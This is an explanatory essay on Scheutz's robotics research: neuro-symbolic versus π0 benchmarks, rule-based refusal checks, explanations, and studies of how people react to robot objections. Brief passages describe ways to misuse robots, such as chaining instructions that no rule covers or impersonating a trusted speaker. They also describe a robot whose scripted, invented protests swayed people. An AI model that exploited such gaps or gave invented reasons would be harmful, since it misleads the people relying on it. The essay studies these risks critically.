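A vision-language-action model turns camera images and text directly into movements, with no readable script in between. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scheutz's laboratory, tested one against a neuro-symbolic system, which uses explicit rules to plan and learned neural controllers to move. The task was a simulated Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a robot arm moves a tower of blocks from one platform to another without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

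For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of π0, an open model from the company Physical Intelligence. One received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi", and the other received a correct command for every step.

| | Neuro-symbolic system | π0, single command | π0, step-by-step commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training demonstrations | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| Training energy (megajoules) | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |
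| Success moving one block | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Success with three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Success with four blocks (not in training) | 78% | 0% | 0% |

The neuro-symbolic system trained in 34 minutes, compared with about 40 hours for each version of π0. It also used about a tenth as much energy per three-block game as the single-command version of π0. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* puts the system's running energy at 5 percent of π0's, lower than the study's figures support.

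Much of the gap on three blocks may come from how reliably each system moves a single block. The puzzle takes seven moves. If π0 gets each move right 87 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it should finish about 38 percent of games (0.87<sup>7</sup>), close to the actual 34 percent. At 99 percent per move, the neuro-symbolic system should finish about 93 percent, close to its actual 95 percent. π0's errors were not fully independent, since it tended to fail early in a game. But Duggan and colleagues also attribute its failures mainly to imprecise movements, and less to getting the steps in the wrong order.

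The four-block puzzle is a better test of planning. The neuro-symbolic system worked out a new sequence, while π0 appeared to repeat the three-block solution from its training. Even the version of π0 that received correct step-by-step commands did this.

The neuro-symbolic system inferred the rules for stacking blocks from 50 demonstrations generated by a program and from labels that people assigned. A user then specified the start and the goal, and a planner found the moves. The result supports the use of explicit steps and conditions, which DIARC's scripts also have, but it doesn't test learning from a spoken lesson. The puzzle also suits a symbolic planner unusually well because it has a few exact rules. Even Gary Marcus, a sympathetic commentator, points out in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the winning system is purpose-built.

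Work from outside Tufts gives the general idea some support. In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026) find that vision-language-action models can manage short skills but remain brittle in long procedures. To address this, they keep the model and add an explicit graph of the task's steps, along with a memory of which ones the robot has completed.

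Physical Intelligence has since produced stronger models than π0, including one presented in *π0.7* (2026) and tested on several kinds of robot. The company describes "language coaching", in which a person talks the robot through a new task step by step, much as in the squat lesson. It tried this on tasks with kitchen appliances for which it had collected no demonstrations. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the model could not load a sweet potato into an air fryer unaided, but succeeded with coaching. The developers found only two related episodes in its training data.

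This is the strongest rival evidence because it shows a neural network following spoken-style instructions through an unfamiliar task. DIARC's advantage is that a lesson produces a script, which the robot can immediately run, describe or send to another robot. With π0.7, the robot can't do the task without a coach until a further model has been trained, for which the developers can use the coaching sessions. Duggan and colleagues did not test π0.7, and their figures for π0 don't show how π0.7 would compare. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside users, who can fine-tune them and run them on their own robots, so a direct comparison on the same spoken lessons should now be easier.

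## Why Scheutz thinks robots that can be instructed and can explain themselves are safer

Scheutz worries less about disobedient robots than about the people who give them orders. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (2016), he and Gordon Briggs, who had recently finished a doctorate at Tufts, imagine robots that obey perfectly. In one example, an owner tells a household robot to pour the olive oil, not realizing that the robot is still standing at the stove. In another, a prankster in a park orders a care robot to buy him a pizza, and it leaves an elderly woman asleep on a bench.

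Across this article and later papers, Scheutz's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will sometimes give robots mistaken or malicious instructions, so a safe robot must be able to refuse.
2. People will keep trusting a robot that refuses only if it gives them the real reason.
3. A robot can give the real reason only if it can inspect its own knowledge, goals and reasoning steps.

A safe and trusted robot therefore needs introspection, which DIARC has and which Scheutz thinks current neural networks lack. Scheutz wrote in *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say “No”* that robots "must be able to disobey in order to obey".

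These premises support refusal and explanation better than they support instruction. Being open to instruction is part of the danger, because it lets people give the robot bad instructions. Instruction improves safety mainly by letting people correct the robot, since a person who hears its reason can change the rule or script behind it on the spot.

### Four checks before obeying

In 2016, Scheutz and Briggs described a Nao robot that ran through a checklist before obeying. When a person told it to walk forward at the edge of a table, it refused because its sonar detected no support ahead. The person said "I will catch you", and the robot stepped off the table into the person's arms. Its makers called it "credulous" because someone who lied about catching it could have wrecked it.

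*Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) groups the questions into four checks. The robot considers whether the speaker has the authority to give the instruction, whether the robot itself is able to follow it, whether its obligations allow it to, and whether doing so would break a norm. A video of a robot running autonomously illustrates each check.

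In an example about authorization, a person who may generally give the robot orders asks it for a mug. The robot has stored the fact `belongsTo(mug, ravenna)` and a rule that using someone's property without their permission is improper. Its script for giving requires that using the object be proper, so it replies "I should not give you the mug", and adds that the mug is Ravenna's and that it needs Ravenna's permission. These two reasons are English translations of the conditions in the rule that blocked the action. The rule covers any handling of the mug, though, so the robot apparently couldn't move it away from a spill either.

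The capability check uses a wheeled robot with no legs. When the instructor asks it to squat, it says that it does not know how, so the instructor teaches it the routine from the earlier squat lesson. When the instructor asks again, the robot goes through the new script step by step, finds no record that it can crouch, and says that it does not know how to crouch down.

The answer "I do not know how" accurately reflects the robot's database, but it could lead a listener to try teaching the robot to crouch, which its body cannot do. Scheutz and colleagues explain that the robot would have said "I cannot crouch down" if its database had included that fact. Adding it takes one line, but someone has to anticipate the need, because introspection only gives the robot access to what has been recorded.

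In the obligation example, the instructor says "Walk backward". The robot must not move into an area it can't confirm is safe, so it replies, "I cannot move back because I do not have rear sensors." The instructor assures it that the area is safe. But when the robot can't verify a fact, it accepts it only from people it has listed as trusted, and this instructor isn't one of them. It answers that it can't know the area is safe "because I do not trust you".

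This check would have kept the 2016 robot from walking off a table because a stranger told it to. But it only assesses who is giving the instruction, so a trusted colleague who hadn't looked behind the robot could still send it down a flight of stairs.

### The knife

In the example for norms, the robot is holding a knife. The instructor tells it to raise its arms, which it does, and then to release the knife. The robot now finds a rule that fits its situation. The rule has four conditions, in which A is the robot and Y is whoever stands in front of it:

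- `raised(A, arms)`: A has its arms up.
- `holding(A, knife)`: A has a knife in its hand.
- `infront(A, Y)`: Y is in front of A.
- `human(Y)`: Y is a person.

When all of these hold, the rule concludes `hasEffect(did(A, releaseObject(knife)), possible(did(harm(A, Y))))`, which means that A could harm Y by letting go. All four conditions are true with the robot as A and the instructor as Y, so the robot infers that releasing the knife could harm the instructor. A more general rule then applies to any action X:

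`∃Y hasEffect(did(A, X), possible(did(harm(A, Y)))) → isUnsafe(did(A, X))`

An action is unsafe if it might harm someone. When X is releasing the knife, the robot derives `isUnsafe(did(self, releaseObject(knife)))`. Every action has the precondition `not(isUnsafe(did(A, X)))`, which now fails. The robot says, "I should not release it, because releasing it is unsafe." It leaves out the step about harming someone to keep the answer short, but could supply it if asked.

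The robot had raised the knife without objecting because no rule connected that movement with harm. The two instructions were harmless separately but dangerous in that order, and the robot caught the danger at the last step because of a handwritten rule about this exact combination. The rule applies only to knives, so scissors or a pan of hot oil would need their own rules. A malicious instructor could look for a sequence that no rule covers. Scheutz and Briggs themselves describe a disgruntled employee who knows a factory robot's limits and tricks it into causing damage that looks like a malfunction.

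Scheutz's main safeguard is simulation. Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024) describes his patent for testing behavior in a simulated clone of the robot's operating system. If the clone fails the test, the system can override the robot's intended action or shut the robot down. This could catch a taught script that raises a knife and then drops it. It would help much less when instructions come one at a time, because a robot told only to raise its arms has no reason to simulate dropping the knife. The test also requires norms for judging the clone's behavior.

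Scheutz doesn't expect engineers to write all of a robot's norms. He prefers the term "norm alignment" to "value alignment" because machines have no values. If he held an open umbrella over his head in a meeting, he would break a social norm without offending anyone's values. He would start robots off with the law and broad principles such as "don't kill, don't steal, be polite", and have them pick up local norms from there. This seems more promising for etiquette than for physical safety, since a robot should get few chances to see what happens when, for example, someone drops a knife on a person.

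Scheutz and colleagues concede that judging instructions in general is "AI-hard", a term for problems that may take human-level intelligence to solve. The robot would have to foresee long-term effects and risks to people who aren't involved, and do so quickly, because people usually want a robot to act at once. They suggest that a robot short of time could refuse whenever there is any chance of a violation, or warn the person that it hasn't checked everything. The warning seems more practical, since almost anything a robot does in a kitchen has some chance of hurting someone.

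### Real reasons and invented ones

Methods for interpreting neural networks often produce a simplified, after-the-fact account of a network's behavior, which may not match what happened inside the network. Scheutz and colleagues write that a system that gives such an account as the reason for its behavior could be "outright deceptive".

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, illustrate the distinction with an old example from the philosophy of science. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun can work out a flagpole's height from its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. In the same way, an account of a robot might predict its behavior well without identifying what causes it.

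Their own system answers "why" questions using the rules that produced the behavior. In a simulated shop, a robot can afford a pair of glasses or a watch, but not both. Its rules are to leave holding as many items as possible and not to shoplift. The second is written in temporal logic, where G means "always":

`∀x. G ¬(holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x) ∧ leftStore)`

The robot must never leave the store holding any item it hasn't bought. This rule has the higher priority, so no number of extra items could justify one theft. The robot buys the glasses and leaves.

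When someone asks the robot why it didn't leave with everything, it looks for the least bad plan that would have achieved this, which is to buy the watch and steal the glasses. It compares that plan with what it did and replies that the alternative "would have broken more important rules".

The robot also works out this explanation afterwards, but the explanation is tied to the decision because the robot ranks the alternatives by the same rules and priorities it used to plan. Arnold and colleagues say that the explanation "well approximates" the robot's actual reasoning, which is a more careful claim than saying that the robot gives real reasons rather than invented ones.

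The person can also ask what the robot would have done under different rules, and then say "Make it so" to adopt them. This best illustrates how instruction could make a robot more accountable, because the person learns which rule caused the behavior and can change it in the same conversation. Presumably someone could also lift the ban on shoplifting this way, so a lot would depend on the authorization check.

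The simulated robot has complete and accurate information about its world, and its actions always have the expected result. The person must also phrase questions in specific ways. A real robot could faithfully explain a decision based on an error, such as mistaking a paid item for an unpaid one.

Scheutz has similar doubts about language models. He told Tufts Now that ChatGPT had summarized his work well but credited him with a book that doesn't exist.

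Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2026) provide some independent evidence in *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters*. They put six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, in charge of a simulated robot helping a ship's mechanic. When the models had access to written procedures, they expressed uncertainty in 93 percent of runs, up from 43 percent, but they made up about as many facts as before (1.6 per run compared with 1.4). A teammate could easily trust them too much because they sounded more careful without being more accurate. The study covers one scenario, with five runs per model in each condition, and newer models have since come out. The researchers also built the rival system used as the standard of correct behavior.

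### Self-assessment before, during and after a task

A robot that can inspect its own scripts can also answer questions about how well it expects to do. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a dancing Nao robot. Before the dance, the robot lists its seven steps and estimates its probability of success at 0.9. When the instructor pauses it partway through, it correctly names the previous, current and next steps. After finishing, it raises the probability to 0.91667. This fits a running average in which the original 0.9 counts as five earlier attempts, since (5 × 0.9 + 1) / 6 = 0.91667.

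The researchers had set the 0.9, so the robot's answer accurately reports a stored number but is little evidence of how well it dances. For a newly taught skill, the robot multiplies the probabilities of the steps, using 0.5 for any primitive action it has never tried. A dance of seven untried movements would therefore get a probability below 1 percent, even if the robot could do all of them easily.

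The estimates also don't account for the robot's surroundings, which matter a lot for tasks such as picking something up from a cluttered table. During the dance, the robot still gives the probability for the whole routine, including the steps it has finished. Frasca and colleagues had not yet enabled it to explain why a task had failed, which is what a person investigating an accident would most want to know.

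### How people respond when a robot objects

Scheutz and Briggs tested whether people would give in to a robot's protests. In front of each participant, a Nao robot finished building a red tower of cans and said it was very proud of the tower. The participant's task was then to command the robot to knock down towers. In one group, the robot obeyed every time. In the other, it protested that it had worked hard on the red tower, then knelt and sobbed, and obeyed only at the fourth command. Everyone in the first group made the robot knock down the red tower, but 12 of the 23 people who saw the protests left it standing.

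In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz repeated the experiment with 42 students to test whether the robot's voice made the difference. Eight of the 21 students who heard the protests spared the tower, as did 11 of the 21 who read them on a laptop screen, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .536). They conclude that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, which is odd because more of the students who read the protests spared the tower.

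A hidden experimenter controlled the robot. In a later review, *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues confirm that the robots in these experiments did no moral reasoning.

The experiments show that a robot's objection can change what people do, but they don't support the claim that people need the real reason. The robot had no pride in its tower and its sobs were scripted, yet about half the participants gave way to the invented reason. Scheutz and Briggs warn that companies could use lovable robots to manipulate the robots' owners into buying things. That risk is a good ethical argument for honest robots, but finding out whether honesty also earns them more trust would require comparing real reasons with invented ones.

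The wording of a refusal also affects how people judge the robot. Briggs and colleagues report an experiment in which 58 people watched videos of a robot turning down improper requests. In one, a player asked it for a hint during a board game. In another, the player asked it to check an absent opponent's wallet for money. The robot either asked whether the person should be requesting this or said outright that it was wrong. Viewers liked the robot less when it rebuked the player for wanting a hint, and there was weaker evidence that they found the question too mild a response to the wallet request.

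This complicates Scheutz's view that robots can be franker than people because they have no reputation to protect, since the person a robot is talking to still has one. Scheutz and colleagues admit that "I do not trust you" is "painfully transparent", and suggest that the robot could instead say that it accepts facts only from certain people.

LeMasurier and colleagues (2024) compared a system that explained failures after they occurred with one that predicted and explained them in advance. People trusted the predictive system more, thought it more intelligent, and found its explanations easier to understand. But more trust is an improvement only if the robot is trustworthy, so researchers would need to check whether people rely on the robot more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

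### When the robot speaks before it checks

A robot can also give the wrong impression without refusing anything. If someone tells it to punch "the student" and two students are present, it may ask which one. Jackson and Williams (2020) point out in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* that this question implies a willingness to punch one of them. Robots asked such questions because they resolved ambiguous words before checking whether the action was allowed. The robot in the knife-handle demonstration similarly said "OK" before checking whether it could find a handle.

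Jackson and Williams built a solution in DIARC. The robot simulates each possible meaning of the instruction before replying. If several are acceptable, it asks only about those. If only one is acceptable, it says it assumes the person meant that one and starts on it. If none are acceptable, it explains why.

They tested the change with 80 people, each of whom watched one of two scripted videos in which an office worker asks a robot to steal the cash box. With the old method, the robot asks whether the worker means the green or the red one, and with the new method it says that stealing either is forbidden. People who saw the new version thought the robot was much less willing to steal. They also judged the theft itself less permissible, with a Bayes factor of 18.7, meaning the data were about 19 times as likely if the new version had this effect as if it had none. Nobody watched a video without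 either reply, so the study can't show whether the question weakened people's objection to stealing or the refusal strengthened it.

Oruganti and colleagues make the broader criticism that DIARC "currently lacks explicit metacognition", in one sentence of a literature review that cites a DIARC paper from 2013. Their own system checks before acting whether it has all the information a plan requires, and asks a teammate for whatever is missing. The knife-handle robot doesn't meet that standard, because it discovered that it didn't know what a handle was only when its search failed. The legless robot does better, since it inspected the squat script and refused before moving. The legless robot and the self-assessments from 2020 answer part of the criticism, but Oruganti and colleagues cite neither paper.

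### When openness helps an attacker

A robot that gives its real reasons also gives them to people who want to misuse it. Scheutz and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would tell an untrusted person whom it trusts. That person could then imitate a trusted voice or get a trusted user's login details. Tufts Now describes the robot's access control as impossible to circumvent, but that is true only if the robot can reliably tell who is speaking.

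The 2022 paper proposes explicit rules about what the robot may tell whom, and leaves the details for later work. Such rules would protect the robot, but strangers would get the least explanation, and they will be most of the people a robot refuses in a hospital corridor or a supermarket.
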